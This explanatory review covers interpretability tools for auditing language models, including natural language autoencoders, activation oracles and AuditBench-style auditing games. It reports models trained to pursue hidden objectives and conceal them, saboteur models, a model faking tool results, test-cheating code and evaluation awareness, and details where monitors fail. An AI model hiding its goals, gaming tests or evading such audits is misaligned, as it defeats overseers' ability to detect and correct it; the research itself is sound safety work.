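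Evaluators can reduce some of these errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the two words swapped, and averages the results, in case the oracle tends to choose whichever word came last. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes sampling several answers and keeping an answer only if enough of the samples agree. This should remove many random guesses, but not a mistake that the question's wording causes every time.

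### Natural language autoencoders

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder encodes a model's internal state and then rebuilds it, but the encoding is a passage of English. It doesn't need a question or a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The describing model receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the internal state inserted where the numbers for a single token would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The rebuilding model stops at the layer the state came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned formula converts its own final state into an estimate of the original one. The rebuilding model never receives the original text or state, so all its information about them comes from the description.

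The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt states, averaged over many states. To make the figure easier to interpret, researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average state. This gives the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (loss with the rebuilt states) / (loss from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the autoencoder's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and an autoencoder that does no better than guessing the average gets 0.

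Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because they have never been trained on a late-layer state in place of a token and write nonsense when given one. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the break. One snippet, about Korean court politics, stopped in the middle of the name "Joseon". Claude wrote that the name needed completing and that the text was a formal historical chronicle. The researchers then trained the describing model to produce such summaries from internal states, and the rebuilding model to produce the states from the summaries. After this training, the FVE was usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

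The summaries are one model's guesses about what goes on inside another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the finished descriptions keep the style of the summaries.

The next stage no longer needs summaries. The rebuilding model can learn by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring its guesses closer to the original states. The describing model needs reinforcement learning because it chooses its words partly at random, so training can't directly calculate how a small change to its weights would alter the loss. Instead, it writes descriptions and gets a reward for each. Suppose it writes three descriptions of the same state, and the rebuilding model's errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Training makes wording like that of the description with the lowest error more likely, and wording like that of the one with the highest error less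 likely. A penalty for drifting far from how it wrote after learning from the summaries helps keep its descriptions readable.

After this stage, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further equal gain took several times as much training. But an autoencoder doesn't have to be retrained for every new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of FVE on lightly retrained versions of the original model.

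An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of a description is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the part about the words is enough to rebuild the state, the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Suppose the describing model wrote "calm" wherever "angry" was correct, and the rebuilding model learned to read "calm" as "angry". The reconstruction scores would stay the same, but human readers would be misled. Denamganaï also cites a milder case from practice, in which researchers began training an autoencoder with implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. It rebuilt internal states almost as well as the normal version, although judges found only about a tenth as many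 of its claims plausible.

### Testing descriptions against known answers

Since FVE can't show whether descriptions are true, researchers also test them on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which the original text settles what an internal state ought to contain. A grader sees the description but not the text. Scores improved during training on every task and for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On text classification, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. The describing model had evidently learned from the summaries most of what this task required. The researchers suggest that information missing from the descriptions may be absent from the state or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. As they acknowledge, a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tasks,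 so the tasks are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that an autoencoder is needed.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model holds but can't report. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the request, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore contain information that the model's answers leave out. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the descriptions.

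They also found that every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the scores for dating books and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve. A developer who used FVE alone to decide when to stop training would have ended up with an instrument that was worse at those two tasks.

Descriptions help least when a reader has to choose between similar accounts. Denamganaï took 96 conversations and paired a short, true account of each with up to eight false ones that changed one or two claims. A language model acting as judge read the description of one internal state from the conversation and picked an account. It scored 0.615, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.563 even with a description from the wrong conversation. When the false accounts came from other conversations, it scored 0.857. It scored 0.999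 on the similar accounts when it read the transcript instead of the description. These figures are for a small Qwen model. Descriptions for a Gemma model helped the judge about twice as much, but still far less than the transcript.

This is a serious weakness for an evaluator, who may need to know whether a model that considered deleting a file decided against it or went ahead. The test is harsher than normal practice in one respect, because the judge saw a description of only one position in each conversation.

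### Looking for hidden codes

The describing and rebuilding models are trained together, so the descriptions could turn into a code that people can't understand. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the summaries in early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE went up.

To look for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the new versions to the rebuilding model. These changes would destroy information hidden in odd word choices or in the order of the passages. They lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap didn't grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of hidden codes.

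A code made of false statements could pass such a test, because a good translation of a false statement is still false. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models that read stories built from templates, where the truth of every statement was known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair came to rely on false wording to rebuild the internal states. Dingeto exposed the codes by using a separately trained rebuilding model. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements kept their influence.

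Denamganaï tried a similar exchange on two autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. An outside rebuilding model made as much use of the Qwen descriptions as the original partner did. It made less use of the Gemma descriptions on one of the tests, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some private conventions. The descriptions of both models failed to separate similar accounts, so such conventions are not the main reason for that failure.

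### Invented details

A description written in plain English can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an example for a rhyming couplet about a hungry man and a carrot. The description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. The text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly states that the sentence gives somebody's real name, but it offers three wrong names.

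In one study, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in descriptions from four released autoencoders were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This count is strict because a reasonable guess counts against a description as much as an outright error does. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge given only a description could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

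Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose along with the FVE. Both results may be right, since the models and counting methods differ. Better reconstruction did not reduce invented details in either case.

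Yet the truth of a claim does affect the reconstruction to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right state and not truth as such. For example, if a text is about Korean history, a description that names the wrong Korean king still helps the rebuilding model produce roughly the right state.

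Claims about themes are more often true than claims about details, partly because a text's general subject seems to leave a stronger trace in an internal state than its particular facts do. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist. When Dingeto changed the specific claims in descriptions one at a time, the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be there. A describing model that writes in specifics therefore has to fill in many of them with something plausible.

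Comparison with sparse autoencoder features also supports the descriptions' themes more than their details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions agreed strongly with the features active in the same states but were often more specific. For example, a feature for Korean history can support a description that mentions a Korean dynasty, but it can't confirm which king the text names.

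Claims are also more likely to be true if they recur in descriptions of neighbouring positions, because a text's subject changes little from one token to the next, while invented details are partly random and tend to change. Suppose a particular false name has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in each of five descriptions, and a true theme has a 6 in 10 chance. If the descriptions were independent, the false name would appear in at least four of the five about once in 2,000 texts, and the theme in about a third of texts. Real descriptions aren't independent, because a misleading cue in the text can cause the same mistake at every position, so recurrence is useful evidence but not proof. Anthropic reads descriptions for their themes and looks for confirmation by other methods.

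Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce invented details during training by having a language model check each description and reward accurate claims. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. Doing it only for the last 50 rounds worked better. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions picked up fewer of the concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the internal states. But the checker could compare a description only with the text and its likely continuations, and it was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state.

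### Testing readings of what a model "believes"

Evaluators often care most about the claims that such a checker has to ignore, such as the claim that a model believes it is being tested. The other instruments have the same problem. To train a probe for this belief, someone has to label the states in which the model holds it. An oracle is trained on questions whose answers are in a text, and no text records what a model believes.

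Researchers can still change something that should affect the belief and see whether the reading changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader check the descriptions for signs that the model recognised a test. They counted the model as aware in a response if any of the 50 descriptions showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

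They then tried three comparisons:

- Signs of awareness appeared more often in tests than in real use. Two of 50 internal coding sessions were false alarms, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
- The researchers added a pattern to the model's internal states that they had derived from prompts announcing a test. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the pattern raised the readings and subtracting it lowered them.
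- They rewrote test questions to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would behave in the same way. The comparison with real use partly answers this objection, because readings stayed low even in conversations flagged for harmful content, whose subjects resemble those of safety tests. A more direct answer would need prompts from real users that look artificial, and tests that look completely natural.

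These comparisons also can't show how strong a belief is. If the method flags 20 percent of responses, that doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a test. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The fifty positions it examined, out of several thousand tokens, mostly missed the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of positions right next to that passage contained no sign of awareness.

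Researchers can check the answers to some questions about a model's processing, such as whether a hint caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model chose the marked option, they ran it again without the mark to see whether its answer changed. They then scored each description on whether it revealed the hint's influence. These scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the internal states may contain little information of this kind. In a similar test on two other models, Denamganaï found that a probe could detect the hint's influence, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of its effect. In those two models, at least, the internal states contained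 information about the hint's influence that the descriptions mostly failed to convey.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it, so they knew the result was false. Some descriptions referred to the made-up result in phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1 percent of descriptions from honest transcripts raised a false alarm. An evaluator who sees such a phrase can check the tool's log to see whether the record exists, though the phrase doesn't prove that the model knew it was deceiving anyone.

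## Controlled tests of whether reading internal states helps evaluators

In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it. If only some of the auditors have a particular tool, the difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the tool helps.

### One hidden objective and four teams

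*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to please reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to ones that could hurt people, such as an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

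*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting active features. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success also depended crucially on access to the training data. That data contained the documents about the Oxford paper, and a team that found one describing the fault would have little left to work out.

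Four teams are also too few to compare tools. Three successes out of four don't even give a precise success rate for skilled teams, since they are compatible with any true rate from about 19 to 99 percent. The teams couldn't repeat the test because they now knew the answer.

In response, Anthropic replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start from scratch as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 percent of runs, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. They found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.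 However, they had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may score lower on an unfamiliar model.

The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the synthetic documents. This makes it harder to tell what the interpretability tools contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool works mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data. That would still help a developer with a huge collection of text, but it would be little use against a fault that no document describes.

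### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore replayed the game with a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text, which included none of the synthetic documents. They trained both tools at the same layer, just before the middle of the model. The describing model began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford paper. The test is still fair, because a developer auditing a real model would also start from a copy of it.

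The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. It had to identify the root cause of the model's misbehaviour and as many of the resulting behaviours as it could. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the model for a recipe, found chocolate in it and read descriptions of the model's internal states across the reply. Some descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the model's turn, described the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases.

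Anthropic reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of runs. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3 percent, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that reading internal states can directly reveal a hidden motive, but much weaker evidence that an audit would catch one, since about six in seven runs with the autoencoder still failed.

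Running more agents would help. Ten independent runs have a 75 percent chance of producing at least one correct report if the success rate is 13 percent, and at most a 26 percent chance if it is 3 percent. But someone would have to pick the correct report out of the ten without knowing the answer.

The researchers also relied on knowledge that an ordinary auditor might lack, choosing the layer because earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward model bias there. When they trained autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the model instead, the descriptions often mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. An auditor who started at the later layer could have found many of these preferences without finding their cause.

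The scoring changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and a report won if it established that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers added a clause crediting evidence from internal states, which the previous year's rubric had undervalued, and checked the new rubric against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The change seems fair, but because the rubric and the auditor are both new, the 12 to 15 percent can't be compared with the 13 percent from 2025.

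The benefit of the natural language autoencoder depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search all of it, the autoencoder still raised their success rate. When they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, search alone did well and the autoencoder added nothing. Despite having less data to search, these agents did better than those with all of it, which assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there.

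The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. It revealed features for single preferences, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder did reveal that idea, which helped explain behaviour the agents had already seen, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

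A tool may work on one model only because of a peculiarity of that model. To test tools more broadly, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They chose 14 behaviours and trained four models to show each one. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model believes will become training data.

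Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. Half of the models learned from transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. At first, models taught from documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts, and those taught from transcripts did so on about 9 percent, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

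The researchers then collected confessions and rewrote them to remove the admissions. In the weaker form of concealment training, a model learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In the stronger form, training also penalised the original confessions, which cut the confession rates to about 2 percent and 1 percent.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each target, or 896 runs per configuration and more than 11,000 in all.

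With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Three of the black-box tools let it question the target in other ways, by writing the first words of the target's reply, having the target write the user's next message, or having the target continue text outside the chat format. In their basic form, these tools did not help, with success rates of 34.5 to 35.0 percent. The researchers then had another model write up to 100 varied prompts for a tool and return all the results together. This raised the success rate to 58.0 percent for text continuation, 53.2 percent for writing user messages and 51.6 percent for supplying first words.

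There were five white-box tools. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the states that accompany confessions. Another two were a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. The last was the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores to a state from an earlier layer. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

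| How the target learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

These averages combine useful tools with a harmful one. On the easiest class (first row), the agent's rate was 11 points lower with steering towards honesty than with chat alone, which implies that it averaged about 51 percent with the other four tools. The activation oracle and steering towards confession did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added little on any class.

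How well the best black-box tool works also depends on the training method. Text continuation with varied prompts exposed 86.6 percent of document-taught models with weaker concealment training and 82.6 percent of those with stronger training. A model that learned its behaviour from documents tends to reveal it when asked to write a document. On transcript-taught models with stronger concealment training, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it. AuditBench therefore gives little support to the idea that white-box tools are especially useful when a model hides its fault well.

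A tool could help a great deal in finding particular faults. One document-taught model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with the activation oracle. Readings from both tools led the agent to AI policy, which it could then ask more about. Two of the black-box tools with varied prompts did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

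Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped with this model. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. The agent found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 runs on a version trained on transcripts.

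AuditBench may understate what white-box tools can do. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't use them on its own conversations. If a model changes its behaviour only for Anthropic staff, its internal states on a generic prompt may contain no sign of this. The agent could give hints to the best black-box tools, which then generated new prompts based on them. In the audit with the natural language autoencoder, the agent could first provoke a behaviour and then read the internal states that accompanied it, which is closer to how a person would use such a tool.

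The scoring also ignores false alarms. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit, and every model in the set has a planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also tested harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. With only two harmless models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 84 percent. The test measured Anthropic's audit as a whole, so it can't show how much reading the models' internal states contributed.

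### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Before running the agents, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool on its own. They ran it on a target and asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output revealed it. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

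In two-thirds of the runs in which agents had a tool for making the target continue a text, they never used it. Some behaviours showed up reliably when another model supplied varied prompts for this tool, but agents given the tool without those prompts found these behaviours in only about 15 percent of runs. Agents also made poor use of a tool that let them write the first words of the target's reply, often choosing words the target would probably have produced anyway.

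A tool can also distract an agent from a strategy that works. Petri, a program that automatically holds test conversations with a model, gave the agent summaries of its 50 most suspicious conversations. The agent then identified a model that defers to users' mistakes more often, with successes rising from 17 of 64 runs with chat alone to 41. But its success with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Steering towards honesty also distracted the agent, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. With this tool, the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

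Even an agent that looks at the right evidence may not understand it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a clue that is easy to recognize only if you already know about the cheating. The agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. They also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model becoming more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, the agents mistook this for flattery.

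So when researchers already know a model's fault and find it in a tool's output, that is weak evidence that an auditor would have found it. The gap between what a tool reveals and what an auditor finds may shrink. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools, and a skilled person might already have understood the programming clue. But the same improvement would also make agents better at asking questions, so it wouldn't necessarily favour white-box tools.

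### When a model's explanations can't be trusted

A black-box evaluator can ask a model to explain itself. If the explanation is true, a white-box tool that seems to work may only be recovering what the model would have said if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what internal readings add from what explanations already provide. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and controlled what the models said about their reasons.

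Each model received ten facts about a case and decided it using a hidden rule based on one to four of them. The rule was a decision tree, a series of checks such as whether the risk score is above 70 and, if so, whether logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false rule based on entirely different facts, and the rest had no training in explanation.

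The predictor, a pair of language models, saw ten of a model's decisions and then predicted that model's decisions on 90 other cases. In some conditions, the predictor also received the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool. The table gives the percentage of decisions the predictor got right, plus or minus about 2 percentage points.

| What the predictor saw besides ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
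|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking for explanations worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were true. When they were missing or false, gradients and relevance patching, a refined form of gradient, improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points. The other tools didn't reliably help in any condition. With only three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points, so a white-box tool helped most when the predictor had seen little behaviour.

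Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal reading can add, for the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here, I is the information the reading gives about the model's next decision beyond what the predictor could learn from the example decisions, the explanation and the new case. If I is zero, the reading can't improve predictions. If I is 0.02 nats (a fair coin toss has about 0.69), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

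To see why most tools failed, the researchers measured what the tools' scores depended on. For the logit lens, which fact it was reading explained 47 percent of the variation in scores, and whether that fact played a part in the rule explained only another 2 percent. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 percent and 56 percent. A model has to represent a car's colour to read about it, even if it ignores colour when deciding. The less successful tools mostly detected that the model had read a fact, while gradients measured whether changing the fact would affect the decision.

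This result supports white-box access more than legibility. Relevance patching calculates its scores from the model's internals, but it doesn't translate an internal state into anything a person could read as a thought. The tools that attempt that translation didn't help the predictor. The predictor also couldn't choose which cases to see, whereas an evaluator with ordinary black-box access could change one fact at a time, watch the decision, and learn much of what the gradients revealed.

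Results from a simple program support this suspicion. The program had no access to the models' internals, but its designers built in the knowledge that each rule was a decision tree. It found the trees that fitted the ten example decisions and combined their votes to make predictions. It scored 77.1 percent on models without explanation training and 78.5 percent on those with false explanations, close to the scores for relevance patching. Much of the advantage of reading internals could therefore come from an informed guess about the form of the rule. Real auditors don't usually have such a guess or work with models that follow such simple rules.

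### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

An auditing game can show quite clearly that a tool helps a certain auditor with a certain model, because the researchers can hold everything else fixed. We can expect the same help with a released model only if faults that nobody planted are about as easy to read as planted ones. AuditBench gives reason to doubt this, since the same behaviour was easier to find when a model had learned it from documents rather than transcripts.

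Szablewski and colleagues tested this more carefully. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, ranging from ordinary retraining on examples of the quirk to mixing the quirk into the preference data used to train the original model. A quirk is easier to detect when a model shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

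The success of the readings still varied widely. One comparison used clean models of a different make, trained on the quirky models' replies. An activation oracle revealed the quirk in 41.1 percent of attempts on the original quirky models but in 16.3 percent on these imitators. Blending the quirk into the original preference data, the method closest to how a fault might arise by accident, gave an average of 10.8 percent. Repeating the training on one quirk with the data in a different order changed the results little, so these differences are probably not due to chance.

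Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves a trace that the tools can detect. A model that learns only by imitating another model's ordinary replies doesn't inherit this trace. Their best results also came from comparing the quirky model with the model it was made from, but an auditor of a real model may have no suitable earlier version. The models in this study were tiny and their quirks trivial, but each change the researchers made for more realistic training could make the readings worse, although mixing in unrelated training data lowered some oracle scores and raised others.

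*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied models without planted faults. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an agent look for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. The original names had evidently misled the model about what the function did.

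Such experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per question. The researchers counted an edit as a real cause if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it changed the frequency by at most 15 points.

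None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These differences were all small enough to be noise. The result was the same for a second model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles, and the other three researchers had helped create natural language autoencoders, so they had a strong reason to make the tools work.

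The readings changed the predictor's answers, but made them worse about as often as better. They usually referred to both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output in only 0.6 percent of cases. This matches the finding in *Pando* that most tools are better at showing what a model represents than what it uses.

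Karvonen and colleagues think that planted faults are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model trained to keep a secret word has that word in its internal states when nothing in the conversation suggests it, an auditor only has to look for the word that doesn't fit. In the random number example, the cause was in the prompt, so an auditor who reads that the model is representing "max" and "min" learns nothing, since those words are already visible in the code.

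The test is biased, however, because it includes only behaviour that somebody can switch on or off by editing a prompt, which the predictor could already read. It would rarely include a hidden objective that the model brings to every conversation, like the one in Anthropic's game. The predictor also couldn't change the internal states and watch the effect, because that would be too close to running the experiment itself. The result is strong evidence against using these tools to explain ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence about hidden motives or whether a model behaved well because it believed it was being tested, since a simple prompt edit wouldn't settle those questions.

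Karvonen and colleagues also had more success with behavioural evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on the results of experiments like these, and it became nearly as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting how edits would change its own behaviour. A different model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen used special access to its own internal states.

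Supporters of internal readings often reply that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, trained before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. This suggests that the autoencoder saved evaluators little work in these cases, since a model could often guess the cause without it.

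All four of those cases began with behaviour that someone had already noticed. An evaluator might also scan the readings from thousands of ordinary conversations for signs of a fault that hasn't yet shown up in a reply. Karvonen and colleagues consider this use valuable, but their test doesn't measure it.

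## What one instrument misses and what several catch together

An evaluator who scans thousands of conversations for hidden faults will find none in most of them. In each case, there may be no fault, or the instrument may have missed it. An instrument can miss a fault because it reads the wrong layer or token position, or because its dictionary has no feature for the fault. It can also miss a fault that differs from its training examples or that shows only across many steps. Ordinary tests of a model's outputs also miss faults, and internal readings sometimes catch these. Using several instruments helps only if they miss different faults.

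### Reading the wrong layer or position

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes for three auditing tasks and varied how many layers the probes could read. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe has to detect the swap. They measured success by AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

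The models in this task were small classifiers with three hidden layers. A probe that could read only their final answers had an AUROC of about 0.5, however much data it had. On average, adding the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. An auditor who stopped at the middle layer could easily have concluded there was nothing more to find.

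The same researchers also looked for lies in four open language models. Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, except in Mistral, where deeper layers kept helping. The best layer therefore depends on both the fault and the model, so someone looking for an unknown fault can't choose it in advance.

Reading every layer is a partial solution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that guards Claude models against attempts to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. A probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4 percent of a collection of known attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

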